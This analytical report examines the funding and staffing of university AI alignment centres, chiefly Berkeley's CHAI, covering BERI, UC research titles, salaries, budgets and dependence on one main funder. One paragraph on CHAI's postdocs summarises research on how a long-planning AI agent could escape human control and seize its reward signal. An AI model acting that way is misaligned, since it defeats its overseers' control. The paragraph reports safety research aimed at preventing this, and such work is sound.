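In April 2026 BERI reported more than 115 active collaborations in 15 countries and more than $8.26 million in grants in 2025, without saying whether it had received that money or paid it out. It was also looking for a deputy director, at a salary of $110,000 to $150,000, who would eventually take over the organization. BERI said a larger nonprofit would split the job into five or six roles, including accounting, legal coordination, human resources and compliance in several countries. It had just published "Coming Up for Air," its first blog post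 in nearly two years.

This is good evidence of demand, but it also means many research groups depend on a few administrators. A center that uses BERI to avoid delays at its university could face new delays if BERI cannot hire fast enough or the handover to a new director goes badly.

### Two employers and a second budget

CHAI describes Russell's executive assistant, J.P. Gonzales, as a BERI employee "embedded at CHAI" to support Russell's research and advocacy. Russell presumably decides what needs doing, while BERI is responsible for pay and employment. This is simple enough when everyone agrees, but if Russell were unhappy with an assistant's work, BERI would have to decide what to do, probably without having seen much of the work.

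A BERI employee's complaint about a professor could be more awkward, because only the university can discipline the professor. Under the policies in BERI's *Transparency*, staff can report harassment to its executive director or anonymously to an outside mediator. BERI can then move an employee or stop working with a research group. There is no public record of such a dispute at CHAI. It would be sensible for the two organizations to agree on who investigates and to tell the employee before the job starts.

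University rules also apply to outside staff working in the lab. Anyone who takes part in research under one of the university's outside awards must comply with its requirements, whoever pays their wages. The Regents must specifically approve most agreements in which the university accepts liability for people other than its own officers, agents, employees, students, invitees and guests. A BERI engineer might count as an invitee or guest, but the university's lawyers would have to decide. If not, BERI or the engineer may have to bear the risk. The parties also need to agree on who owns the engineer's code, because the engineer has no employment contract with Berkeley.

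Critch has a possible conflict of interest because he founded BERI, the nonprofit that receives money to help CHAI, and also works part-time at CHAI. That doesn't mean he has acted improperly, and BERI has a conflict-of-interest policy. But a donor who wants to know whether BERI's help is worth the cost should ask someone without ties to both.

BERI's help can also end abruptly. One survey respondent lost access to it after leaving the organization BERI supported and had to move a project's operations elsewhere. In 2026, BERI advertised a six-month, ten-hour-a-week assistant job at a Princeton robotics lab, with an extension likely only if fundraising succeeded.

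BERI has donors of its own. By July 2022 it had received more than $7 million from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, over twice as much as from Open Philanthropy. The Future of Life Institute, which was already funding Russell before CHAI opened, also supported BERI's work with the center, according to the institute's *2023 Grants*. But much of the money for CHAI's engineers, computing and interns came from the five Open Philanthropy grants, and Open Philanthropy also funded the center's core budget. BERI can spare CHAI the delays of a slow purchasing office, but if Open Philanthropy stopped giving, CHAI could lose BERI's help when it most needed it.

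## Research posts outside the tenure track

BERI can lend a lab an engineer for a few months, but a center with a five-year gift can also create jobs at the university. Most of these jobs are outside the tenure track and last only as long as the funding. People often call the holders staff scientists, but the University of California has no such title. It has several official titles for these jobs, which determine a researcher's pay, contract length and how easily they can apply for grants.

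### The University of California's titles

Postdocs usually work with one professor. Specialists make technical contributions to a research team, and the junior ones may have only a bachelor's degree. Project scientists are more independent than specialists and contribute their own ideas, but they ordinarily work under a professor or professional researcher. Professional researchers are the most senior. The University of California's *Project (e.g., Scientist) Series* (2003) requires them, but not project scientists, to have the same capacity for independent research and leadership as professors.

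CHAI has also had research engineers, who write software for research projects. A center could hire one as a specialist, as a project scientist if the engineer has a doctorate or the equivalent, or in an ordinary staff job. "Research engineer" can also be an official title for a professional researcher in engineering, a much more senior post.

| Title | Yearly pay | Usual time at each pay step |
|---|---|---|
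| Postdoc | At least $71,491 to $85,736, depending on experience | One year |
| Specialist | $64,100 to $75,700 for the lower grades at one Berkeley center in 2024–25 | — |
| Project scientist | $100,400 to $229,000 | Two or three years |
| Professional researcher | $128,600 to $281,600 | Two or three years |
| Doctoral student working half-time | $38,088 to $53,760 | — |

These are the rates for 2026–27, except for specialists. The postdoc minimums come from UCSF's *Pay and Benefits* and apply on every campus. The figures for the two senior titles come from the scales for business, economics and engineering, which probably apply to most technical alignment researchers. An assistant project scientist on the general scale starts at $79,400, according to the University of California's *Represented Project (e.g., Scientist) Series*. A philosopher could therefore start $21,000 below a computer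 scientist with the same title at the same center.

There is no maximum salary for postdocs, so a well-funded center can use its gift to pay more than the scale and compete for them. The Center for Effective Global Action, a development economics center at Berkeley, added $19,000 to the minimum for each of its postdocs in 2024–25, which raised a first-year postdoc's salary from $66,737 to $85,737.

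The United Auto Workers (UAW) negotiates pay for all of these groups. According to the University of California's *2026-27 Salary Scales for Represented Academic Appointees* (2026), the scales for project scientists, professional researchers and specialists rose 3.5 percent in July 2026, and the postdoc scale rose by the same percentage in October. Postdocs already paid above the minimum also had to get at least 3.5 percent. The student researchers' contract runs until the end of 2029, and UC Davis' *Contract Highlights* lists a yearly increase of 6 percent at the bottom of their scale. The gift that funds a center has to cover these raises, though the center's director has no say in them.

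### How long a post lasts

The university normally limits postdocs to five years, including time at other institutions, and allows a sixth only by exception. Khanh Nguyen spent a year as a postdoc at Princeton before joining CHAI, so he would have had about four years left under the normal limit when he arrived.

Assistant and associate project scientists get contracts of up to two years, and full project scientists get up to three. A contract normally ends on June 30, when the university's financial year ends, or when the funding ends. A center can renew it, but some campuses limit a person to eight years at the assistant rank, including any time as an assistant professional researcher.

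This schedule fits poorly with a five-year gift. An assistant project scientist who starts on the first pay step normally spends two years on each of the first four steps, so promotion to associate can take eight years. Someone CHAI hired on the first day of a gift would be on the third step when the money ran out.

As an exception, the chancellor can appoint associate and full project scientists without an end date if long-term funding seems likely, but they must be told in writing that they don't have tenure. Five years of money from one donor may not be enough to justify such an appointment. The rules date from 2003, before these researchers had a union contract, and the contract takes precedence where the two differ.

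A project scientist doesn't usually serve as a principal investigator, though a chancellor can make exceptions. UC San Diego allows project scientists to be co-principal investigators alongside a professor or research scientist, and its vice chancellor for research considers exceptions for those with strong potential for independent work. The restriction matters most when a gift is about to end, because a project scientist, unlike a professor, may need special permission or a professor willing to join the application to seek a replacement grant.

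Becoming a professional researcher would help, but the University of California's *Professional Research Series* (2003) states that a researcher who can secure independent funding does not automatically get the title.

Project scientists have no teaching duties and need a separate faculty title to teach. They don't belong to the Academic Senate, which controls the conditions for degrees. They can help a doctoral student with experiments every day, but a professor would normally have to be the student's formal supervisor.

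A fixed-term contract expires on its end date, but if the money runs out sooner, the university's layoff rules apply. UCLA's *Project (e.g., Scientist) Series* makes department chairs responsible for keeping each project scientist informed of how long the funding will last, which is a sensible rule for any center with one main donor.

Oxford also hires many researchers on fixed-term contracts, but British law gives them more protection. After four years of successive fixed-term contracts, an employee normally becomes permanent unless the employer has an objective reason for using another one. A researcher with at least two years' service can usually claim redundancy pay if the job ends because funding runs out. Permanent researchers don't have tenure, and the university can still make them redundant. However, Oxford has to go through a dismissal process and often pay compensation, while a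 California contract can simply expire on its end date.

### CHAI's scientists and engineers

CHAI has filled some of these jobs with people unlikely to get or want a computer science professorship. Andrew Critch is a part-time research scientist who, according to CHAI, spends most of his time running the company Encultured AI. He previously worked as a stock trader and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk. His interests include logical uncertainty (uncertainty about facts that one could in principle work out) and the race between companies or countries to develop AI.

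In a 2022 paper, Critch and CHAI colleagues studied teams in which every member wants the same outcome and follows the same strategy. They showed that if no small change to the shared strategy would improve the result, no single member can do better by switching to any other strategy. This sort of theory needs little money or equipment, so it suits a part-time post. But someone with a company to run has less time to train junior researchers.

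Jonathan Stray, a senior scientist at CHAI, has an even less typical background. He was an editor at the Associated Press, taught computing and journalism at Columbia, and developed graphics algorithms for Adobe. He works on recommender systems, the software that chooses which news stories or posts a person sees. He has master's degrees in computer science and journalism, and CHAI lists no doctorate for him, so the university would probably have to make an exception to appoint him as a project scientist. Ian Baker, the research engineer who works with him, previously built recommender systems and machine learning infrastructure at Dropbox.

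Stray also joined Brandie Nonnecke of Berkeley's CITRIS Policy Lab, the Center for Democracy and Technology and others in filing a brief with the US Supreme Court in a case about whether platforms should be liable for recommending other people's content. The group argued that liability should depend on whether a platform contributed to harm, and that singling out one type of algorithm would discourage companies from developing safer ones. The Court avoided ruling on the law that protects platforms, so it is hard to know how much the brief mattered, though Russell reported that it came up in oral arguments and that the Court ultimately agreed with its position. A postdoc looking for a faculty job might reasonably have spent the time on another conference paper instead.

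Justin Svegliato, a research scientist at CHAI, works on making autonomous systems follow ethical theories such as utilitarianism. He has also written papers with CHAI's doctoral students, including one with Rachel Freedman and others on how an AI system should learn from several human teachers. Even if staff scientists cannot formally supervise doctorates, they can help a center whose professors are busy by working with students in this way.

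### CHAI's postdocs

CHAI lists Michael Cohen, Cameron Allen, Ben Plaut and Khanh Nguyen as postdocs working with Russell. All four earned their doctorates at other universities, and they work on quite different problems.

Cohen, who came from Oxford, studies AI agents that plan far ahead. He has identified conditions under which such an agent could be expected to escape human control so that it can control its own inputs. For example, an agent that seized its reward signal could give itself the highest reward forever. Cohen has worked on several idealized designs to prevent this, such as keeping the agent in an isolated environment or having it imitate people. He has also worked on regulation to prevent human extinction.

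Plaut, from Stanford, studies how models behave on unfamiliar inputs. He thinks many safety failures are failures of generalization, in which a model learns something that works in training but not elsewhere. He wants methods that have a theoretical basis, help with current systems and might still work on much more advanced ones.

Allen studied at Brown and works mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. He is interested in abstraction, or how a system can leave out unimportant details when making decisions, and in whether this could make AI systems easier to understand.

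Nguyen, who earned his doctorate at the University of Maryland, develops ways for AI agents to learn from feedback in ordinary language and to ask questions when uncertain. His earlier research used human ratings to train systems that generate text, an approach that later became common for language models.

It is unclear how long the four have stayed or whether they are still there, because CHAI gives no dates for them and its list is outdated. Dates are available for several people who have left.

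| Person | Job at CHAI | Years | Where they went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karthika Mohan | Postdoc | 2017–2021 | Assistant professor, Oregon State |
| Erdem Bıyık | Postdoc | 2022–2023 | Assistant professor, University of Southern California |
| Alex Turner | Research fellow | 2022–2023 | Research scientist, Google DeepMind |
| Cody Wild | Research engineer | 2018–2021 | Research software engineer, Google |
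| Steven Wang | Research engineer | 2018–2021 | Master's degree, ETH Zurich |

Mohan works on causal inference, Bıyık on robots that learn from human feedback, and Turner on how training leads an AI system to form values. Two of the three got tenure-track jobs, which a postdoc is supposed to make possible. Five people are too few to calculate a success rate, and a center has some reason to list mainly the alumni who did well. Nobody in the table stayed longer than about four years. CHAI seems to have been good at helping people start their careers, but there is much less evidence that it could employ them long term.

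The two engineers each stayed about three years. Wang began at CHAI as an intern and became an engineer. About a year after leaving, he co-wrote a 2022 paper on "imitation," a software package for training systems to copy a demonstrator. Other researchers can keep using such software after its developer leaves if someone maintains it.

### What $2.4 million a year buys

CHAI's 2021 renewal averaged about $2.4 million a year. Suppose a center with the same income wants two staff scientists, an engineer, four postdocs and six doctoral students. One scientist is an associate project scientist on the lowest step of that rank in the University of California's *Represented Project (e.g., Scientist) Series Business/Economics/Engineering* scale. The other is an associate professional researcher on the lowest step of that rank in the university's *Represented Professional Research Series*. The postdocs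 are in their second year and earn $19,000 above the minimum. The students work half-time all year on the third pay point of the university's *Graduate Student Researcher* scale.

Benefits are added on top of pay. Each campus sets its own rates, so the example uses UC Santa Barbara's for 2026–27. *Composite Benefit Rates (CBR)* (2026) lists them as 48 percent of pay for academic and salaried staff, 21.9 percent for postdocs and 1.2 percent for students. The engineer's salary and the $22,000 per student for tuition, fees and health insurance are assumptions.

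| Post | Pay per person | Total yearly cost with benefits |
|---|---|---|
| One associate project scientist | $121,800 | $180,000 |
| One associate professional researcher | $155,900 | $231,000 |
| One engineer | $150,000 | $222,000 |
| Four postdocs | $93,140 | $454,000 |
| Six doctoral students | $43,356, plus $22,000 in tuition and other costs | $395,000 |
| **Total** | | **$1,482,000** |

That leaves $918,000, before fees and administrative staff. Berkeley charges an administrative fee on research gifts, according to UC Berkeley's *Assessment and Distribution of the Campus Philanthropic Allocation and Research Administrative Fee* (2006). If the fee were 10 percent, the remainder would fall to $678,000. Two administrators at $120,000 each would cost another $355,000 with benefits. The center would then have about $323,000 a year for computing, travel, workshops and the professors' summer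 salaries. That is less than half of what Jacob Steinhardt's lab gets for computing alone.

If all staff and student costs rose by 3.5 percent a year while the gift stayed at $2.4 million, the remainder would also shrink, to about $50,000 in the fifth year. The center would have to spend less than it could afford in the early years, let some posts lapse or raise more money.

Other assumptions make less difference. UCLA's somewhat lower benefit rates for academics and postdocs would save about $20,000 on the research team. Employing the students full-time over a three-month summer would add about $65,000 in wages.

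Whether the money is a gift matters much more. Berkeley's overhead rate for sponsored research is just over 60 percent, according to the Lawrence Hall of Science's *Contracts & Grants*. A sponsored grant at the full rate, with the usual exemption for tuition, would add more than $800,000 to the cost of the same research team, leaving roughly $100,000 of the $2.4 million for everything else. Many foundations refuse to pay the full rate, so this is close to the worst case, but it shows why a director would prefer a gift.

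Doctoral students are by far the cheapest people on the team, at about $66,000 each. The project scientist costs almost as much as three students, and the professional researcher as much as three and a half. A center that mainly wants to train new researchers should spend most of its money on students. But students take years to become productive and need someone to teach them, so replacing every scientist with students would save less than it appears to.

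CHAI had roughly 25 doctoral students in 2020. At $66,000 each, that many would cost about $1.65 million a year, more than two-thirds of the renewal. CHAI could support a group that size only if much of the money came from elsewhere, such as the professors' own grants, fellowships and teaching jobs.

### Is it a good job?

The main attraction of these posts is time for research. A project scientist doesn't have to teach, sit on committees or win grants to be promoted, whereas an assistant professor has to do all three while supervising students and preparing for a tenure decision. For someone who mostly wants to do research, a few years as a staff scientist could easily be more productive than the same years as an assistant professor.

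The job is also well paid by university standards. The lowest project scientist salary on the engineering scale is about 40 percent above the minimum for a new postdoc, and a full professional researcher can earn more than $280,000. Independent nonprofits can set salaries without following university pay grades. The salary BERI advertised for a deputy director suggests that a small nonprofit doesn't necessarily pay more than Berkeley, though that is an administrative job.

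AI companies pay much more than university centers, and the leading ones often pay researchers several hundred thousand dollars a year in salary, plus stock. A center can pay above the university's scale with approval, but matching a company's offer for even two or three people would use up a large part of its gift. So it has to attract people who want to publish freely, work on unfashionable problems or become professors.

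Project scientists can rise through three ranks and eventually earn twice their starting salary, so the usual complaint that staff scientists have no path upward is partly wrong. But none of these promotions brings tenure, a sabbatical or membership in the Academic Senate. A scientist could do excellent work for ten years and still lose the job because a donor changed its priorities.

Scientists on ordinary grants aren't much more secure than those funded by gifts. The University of California's *ASE Compensation Fact Sheet* (2026) warns that federal agencies' shift toward paying for grants upfront is shortening projects and giving researchers less flexibility. A gift that guarantees five years of money looks secure by comparison. Insecurity becomes serious near the end of the gift, when the best researchers have the most reason to look for other jobs and can find them most easily.

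The arrangement therefore works best for people who don't need it to last. Critch has a company, and a postdoc expects to leave after a few years anyway. It is worse for a mid-career researcher who wants to build a long program and would depend on repeated renewals. To keep such people, a center could reserve part of the gift to guarantee them a year or two of pay after a failed renewal. At the salaries in the example, one extra year for both staff scientists would cost about $411,000.

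### Do staff scientists and engineers make a lab more productive?

It is hard to tell from the number of papers a lab publishes whether staff scientists make it more productive. Successful labs can afford more staff, so a lab with several staff scientists might publish more even if they added nothing. The study of Howard Hughes Medical Institute investigators didn't isolate the effect of hiring staff either. A fair test would have to compare similar labs before and after some of them got money specifically for staff.

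The evidence from alignment research is weaker. Open Philanthropy paid for more engineers at CHAI after consulting professors and students, who knew where their projects were getting stuck but also stood to benefit from the hires. Papers that staff scientists write with students, and software such as "imitation", show that these posts produce useful work, but not whether CHAI would have produced more by spending the same money on postdocs.

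The Kempner Institute at Harvard is a much larger version of the same idea. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropy of Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, pledged it $500 million over 15 years. The institute studies intelligence in brains and machines, so alignment isn't its main subject, but it trains and analyzes the kind of models that many alignment researchers now need. According to its *Annual Report* (2025), the institute had 20 research fellows and a permanent research and engineering team, and it supported 49 doctoral students.

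That team helps people use the institute's computing cluster, contributes to workshops on subjects such as building a language model's architecture from scratch, and maintains a public computing handbook. About 5,600 people in 101 countries have used the handbook since February 2024. In 2025 the institute's members ran more than 750,000 computing jobs, using over 3 million hours of processor time. Even at an assumed $2 an hour, renting that much computing would cost $6 million, two and a half times CHAI's average yearly income from its renewal.

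Some members of the team also do research. Nikhil Anand, a senior machine learning research scientist, supervised a study of training language models with less precise numbers to save computing power. The group, led by the doctoral student Chloe Huangyuan Su, found that training could suddenly become unstable at large scale. Keeping more precision in the signals that pass through the network helped, as did using the less precise numbers only to compute the model's output, not to calculate how to correct its errors. A student working alone might have struggled to run enough large experiments to find this.

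The Kempner Institute also attracts people who have other options. Alexander Damian postponed a faculty job at MIT to become a fellow, and former fellows have gone to Meta, Apple, Johns Hopkins and the University of British Columbia. The institute credits its recruiting to its computers as well as its people, so the engineering team is only part of the reason. Engineers are much more useful with a large cluster to work on. A center with CHAI's budget could afford one or two good engineers, but it would probably have to give up other posts to buy them enough computing power.

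## Depending on one funder

Open Philanthropy provided about 80 percent of CHAI's known funding when the center opened in 2016, and almost the same share from 2021 to 2025. A donor that important can influence a center without giving it instructions, and losing that donor can do the center great damage.

### How concentrated CHAI's funding is

In 2016, Open Philanthropy listed Russell's other funding sources as the Leverhulme Trust, the Future of Life Institute and DARPA. Counting only half of the ten-year Leverhulme money, they add about $1.4 million to the five-year founding gift, for a total of about $6.9 million.

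Economists measure concentration in a market by squaring each company's share and adding the squares. The same index works for a center's funders:

index = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

Here each s is one funder's share of the total. A single funder gives an index of 1, and four equal funders give 0.25. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal funders that would be just as concentrated. For CHAI in 2016, the sum is:

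0.80² + 0.11² + 0.05² + 0.04² ≈ 0.66

This is equivalent to having about 1.5 equal funders. Even that understates the dependence on Open Philanthropy, because Russell had already committed most of the other money or was about to. Open Philanthropy was close to being the only funder of new work. A grant from the National Science Foundation, where Russell had an application pending, would have lowered the index to about 0.40, or 2.5 equal funders.

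For 2021 to 2025, Open Philanthropy's money includes the $11.96 million renewal and two grants to BERI for its work with CHAI. One was the $1.13 million for a computing cluster. The other, for interns, was $500,000 until Open Philanthropy raised it to $1.05 million in May 2025.

The second-largest donor was Jaan Tallinn, who gave through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which evaluates applications and recommends grants for a few wealthy donors to make. In December 2020, CHAI (2020) announced $799,000 for the center (the fund's own list says $779,000) and $247,000 for BERI's work with it. Tallinn made four more awards totaling $1.95 million for CHAI's work between 2021 and 2023. Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, added $250,000.

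The table counts the December 2020 awards in the second period because CHAI is very unlikely to have spent them before 2021. It assumes that Leverhulme kept paying at the same rate. A dash means that no figure is known.

| Funder | Five years from 2016, as planned | Share | 2021–2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $5.56 million | 80% | $14.13 million | 78% |
| Jaan Tallinn | — | — | $2.97 million | 16% |
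| Leverhulme Trust | $0.75 million | 11% | $0.75 million | 4% |
| Future of Life Institute | $0.34 million | 5% | — | — |
| DARPA | $0.28 million | 4% | — | — |
| Jed McCaleb | — | — | $0.25 million | 1% |
| **Concentration index** | **0.66** | | **0.64** | |
| **Equivalent equal funders** | **1.5** | | **1.6** | |

Without the December 2020 awards, Open Philanthropy's share of the second period would be 83 percent and the index 0.70.

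The largest gap in these figures is government money. CHAI's professors have project grants for their own labs, and no public total exists for how much of that money supports CHAI's research. The table also leaves out some gifts, including more than $120,000 that CHAI had received from Effective Altruism Funds by June 2022, according to EA Forum. But CHAI would have needed $10.2 million more from other sources, about $2 million a year, to bring Open Philanthropy's share down to half.

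The table understates the dependence on Open Philanthropy in one way. Of Tallinn's $2.97 million, $898,000 was for Andrew Critch's work at CHAI, $1.29 million went to BERI, and only $779,000 went to the university for the center's general use. Open Philanthropy provided about 94 percent of the known donations for general use, which a director can spend most freely.

Tallinn's support for the center also seems to have faded. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list has no award naming CHAI after the first half of 2023. In 2024 Tallinn gave $365,000 for the work of Emma Pierson, one of CHAI's professors, rather than for the center itself.

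Funding at other centers is no better spread. FOCAL, the Carnegie Mellon lab, has an index of 0.76 based on its two founding gifts. Binghamton's new center has $30 million from a group of donors and $25 million from the State University of New York, so its index is at most 0.50, the same as a center with two equal funders.

### When two funders are really one

The index treats every funder as independent, which can be misleading. CHAI's second-largest funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, had old ties to the center and to BERI, the nonprofit working beside it. The fund started in 2019 with about $2 million from BERI, which Critch had founded and Tallinn had funded.

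In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund began recommending grants for Dustin Moskovitz to make, as it already did for Tallinn. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna are the main donors behind Open Philanthropy, CHAI's largest donor. BERI got $221,000 from Tallinn and $328,000 from Moskovitz. A University of Chicago lab that studies existential risk got $19,000 from Tallinn and $310,000 from Moskovitz.

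A research group could easily apply to this fund to reduce its dependence on Coefficient Giving and end up with more of Moskovitz's money. Applying still has some benefit, because different people evaluate the application and may not misjudge the group if Coefficient Giving's staff do. But the group has no extra protection if Moskovitz loses interest or much of his wealth.

Some donors who look separate also share advisers. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) reports that its staff advise more than 20 individual donors who give significant amounts to AI safety. These donors make their own decisions, but a center that Coefficient Giving's staff rate poorly might have trouble raising money from several of them.

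### Choosing the director

A funder may have the most influence before a center opens, when it decides whom to support. Open Philanthropy chose Russell partly because he had been concerned about AI's long-term effects since the 1990s, so it didn't need to change his mind.

If one funder pays for most alignment centers, senior professors who share its concerns will lead most of them. A professor who thinks AI's main danger is, say, discrimination by banks and employers will have to look for funding elsewhere. As a result, the field can look more united than computer scientists in general, even if nobody changes their opinions.

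After the founding, Berkeley's control over appointments limits this influence, though Open Philanthropy can always decline to fund Russell's successor.

### Renewal

A gift has no deliverables, so Open Philanthropy couldn't insist on a particular result from CHAI in the third year, though it could decide not to give again in the fifth. It has published so little about why it renewed CHAI's gift that a director has to guess what would put the next one at risk.

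The jobs of many postdocs and staff scientists depend on the gift, and so does the funding of some doctoral students. A tenured director who argues with the donor is mostly risking other people's jobs, and a considerate director might be more cautious for that reason. This weakens the usual argument that a tenured director can refuse to go along with a donor.

There is no public evidence that Open Philanthropy has used grant renewal to change CHAI's research. The one renewal it announced was early and large, which suggests the funder is fairly relaxed. This is weak evidence, though, because outsiders would probably see the same thing if the two had disagreed and the center had given way.

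A center can also suffer from problems at its funder that are unrelated to its own work. Coefficient Giving admits that it was slow to act on its view that progress in AI had made technical safety research more valuable, and that it was still catching up in 2025. Its staff have blamed some of the delay on a shortage of people who could evaluate technical grants. A center with no other large funder to apply to had to wait.

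### Guessing what the funder wants

Researchers often choose topics they think they can get money for. When they share one main funder, they all try to guess that funder's preferences.

Open Philanthropy has made it easier for researchers to guess what it will fund. *A Call for AI Safety Research* listed the areas that Open Philanthropy and its technical advisers considered most useful. Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million on them in five months, almost 17 times what CHAI's renewal provided in an average year. The call also invited people who had barely thought about these topics, so Open Philanthropy clearly meant to change what some researchers worked on. A public list is fairer than private hints, but it probably has more influence on what researchers choose to study.

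A flexible gift partly protects a center from this. A CHAI postdoc can work on an idea that isn't on the list without writing a new application. But the postdoc will need another job within a few years, perhaps in a lab that depends on the same funder.

*Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, by two of the funder's leaders, Berger and Oehlsen, gives the best reply to this concern. They say Open Philanthropy deliberately gave recipients a lot of flexibility and funded people who disagreed with it and with each other. For example, it funded one group that found language models could help untrained people develop new pathogens, and another that found the models available then did not substantially increase the risk of a biological attack. It also gave the top prize in an essay contest to a paper that strongly challenged Open Philanthropy's views on AI risk.

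These are good examples, and few funders could offer similar ones. But in each case the researchers disagreed about how large a catastrophic risk is. Berger and Oehlsen say openly that they focus on the highest-stakes risks, so someone who thinks the whole subject deserves less attention has less reason to expect their support. The funder seems more willing to support research that reaches unwelcome conclusions about these risks than research on other questions.

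Some researchers worry that funders will punish criticism. Two academics who published a critique of research on existential risk said they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper. One of the disagreements was about whether funders might stop supporting them and their institutions. This shows that people were afraid, but not that any funder retaliated. Fear can still affect research, since the easiest way to avoid such a dispute is to write about something else.

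### A shared reputation

A center also shares some of its main donor's reputation. When CHAI's researchers advise governments or file a court brief, an opponent can point to the donor instead of answering the argument. The donor's reputation matters little for a theorem, which readers can check themselves.

Coefficient Giving acknowledges that a policy group's funding sources affect its influence, and that right-of-center groups benefit from having recognizably right-of-center funders. Many of its leading recipients want only a minority of their money to come from any one source. If such a group sets the limit at half, each dollar from another donor lets it accept one more dollar from Coefficient Giving.

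The same limit would have cut CHAI's total funding for 2021 to 2025 by 56 percent. CHAI had about $4 million in known funding from other donors, so it could have accepted only $4 million from Open Philanthropy and would have had to turn down more than $10 million. For a center that mainly does technical research, that seems like far too much funding to give up to look more independent. Finding separate money for the policy work would make more sense.

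Matching offers are a cheaper way to attract other donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund now promises some groups money on the condition that they raise funds elsewhere. Coefficient Giving has occasionally offered to match other donations dollar for dollar.

### The critics' case

The most developed criticism of this kind of funding goes beyond individual centers. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the very long-term future have formed a single community with its own ways of producing knowledge. They studied the community's online forums, career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research and prize competitions, and concluded that these activities reinforce each other.

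A student might join a campus group, read the community's forums, get career advice from one of its organizations and then take a research job that the same donors fund. At each step the student mostly meets people who already think advanced AI could be catastrophic. Researchers may agree partly because of how they entered the field, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

Interviewed by Hendrix in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), Ahmed expressed concern about computer science professors who took money from a donor close to effective altruism, thinking of it as just another grant and not looking into the donor's larger aims. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue containing Ahmed's paper, argued in the same interview that donors were deliberately drawing scientists and policy experts toward one ideology, leaving less room for other ideas.

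Critics also object to which problems get money. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed says belief in a coming artificial general intelligence attracts far more funding than work on the everyday harms AI already causes. The book chapter *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector* finds that these donors focus unusually heavily on technical problems rather than social ones. It also points to a tension in trying to make AI safer through the companies building more powerful AI.

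This account convincingly explains how a field can become insular, but it fits CHAI less well than the field as a whole. Russell had made a career in mainstream AI before donors of this kind existed. CHAI's postdocs came from ordinary doctoral programs. Jonathan Stray studies recommender systems, which affect billions of people now. A university center may even partly remedy insularity, since its members have to publish in the same places as everyone else and work down the hall from colleagues who disagree with them.

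The criticism also doesn't show that the community is wrong about AI, since an insular group can still be right. Many scientists who never depended on these donors now share its concerns.

### How large the funder is in the field

Coefficient Giving doesn't dispute that it is too dominant. In 2025 it said that it and Good Ventures made up "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety, and that other funders could correct its blind spots. It was appealing for more donors at the time, so it had a reason to stress the problem, though funders don't often publicize their blind spots.

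A 2026 count of papers at three leading machine learning conferences found 120 safety papers that credited Open Philanthropy in their acknowledgments. The next philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, was credited in 10, and the Future of Life Institute in 8. The Long-Term Future Fund isn't fully separate from the other donors, since Tallinn gave it more than $2 million in 2021.

However, those 120 papers are only about 5 percent of the safety papers in the count. Most of the others had no visible link to any of the safety organizations or funders included in the search, and the share of papers with such a link fell from five of nine in 2019 to about 16 percent in 2026. Open Philanthropy therefore dominates philanthropy for AI safety but not AI safety research as a whole. A professor can now do this research on ordinary grants or company money, but a center has fewer funding options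 because project grants rarely pay for an executive director or a postdoc with no fixed project.

The dependence is also one-sided, since an end to the funding would transform CHAI but hardly change the funder's budget. Coefficient Giving estimates that donors gave $9 billion to $15 billion to limit climate change in 2023, about 20 times what they gave to AI safety in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety. CHAI's renewal averaged about half a percent of that or less per year.

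### When a funder collapses

The field's best-known sudden loss of funding came in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had set up the Future Fund, a charitable program that supported AI safety among other causes. Some of the fund's grants paid for course buyouts, which free a professor from teaching for a semester to do research.

The Future Fund's staff resigned. They had recently opened a contest with prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work on the future of AI, and an update to the announcement warned that the prizes would probably never be paid. It encouraged people to save their entries for a similar contest that Open Philanthropy would run in 2023, so the Future Fund's collapse made people more dependent on the remaining funder.

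Universities could lose money they had already received. When a company goes bankrupt, its lawyers can try to recover gifts it made in the preceding years to pay its creditors. Stanford had received about $5.5 million from FTX and related organizations, largely for work on pandemics. In September 2023, the university said it would return all the money.

Suppose a donor promises a lab $600,000 over three years and goes bankrupt after paying the first $200,000. The lab has spent $150,000 of that on a postdoc and a doctoral student. It won't get the other $400,000, and the bankruptcy lawyers want the first payment back. The lab has only $50,000 left, so someone has to find another $150,000 to repay it, and the postdoc and student still need to be paid.

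A large university can usually cover a loss like this and may decide to protect the student, whereas a small nonprofit might have to close. This is one advantage of having a host university, although the university has no obligation to keep a center's research program going.

The bill would be much higher for a whole center. If a center with six doctoral students lost its gift after two years, supporting them for three more would cost about $1.2 million, using the Berkeley estimate of $66,000 per student per year. That doesn't include postdocs or staff scientists.

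Coefficient Giving shows no sign of collapsing, and its money doesn't come from a fraud. CHAI is much more likely to lose its funding because Coefficient Giving decides not to renew it, and that decision would at least come at a predictable time. A director can prepare for either a collapse or a non-renewal by keeping a reserve and by not promising a student five years of funding from a gift with two years left.

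### The new money of 2026

Centers may soon have many more possible donors. Stan reported in September 2026 that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects wealth from AI companies to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four or five times what the Gates Foundation gives annually. The projection covers all causes and depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public. Anthropic did so in November.

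Even 0.1 percent of this would transform university alignment research. It would come to $40 million a year, more than twice what CHAI received directly from Open Philanthropy in its three awards. Some employees of AI companies already care about safety, so that much is plausible.

However, the new donors would have much in common. Suppose a center gets half its money from Coefficient Giving and the rest in equal parts from three people who became rich at Anthropic. Its index is 0.33, the same as if it had three equal funders. But if Anthropic's shares crash, all three may stop giving at once. Counting them as one funder raises the index to 0.50. Moskovitz and Tallinn were also early investors in Anthropic, so even the older money isn't entirely independent of the company.

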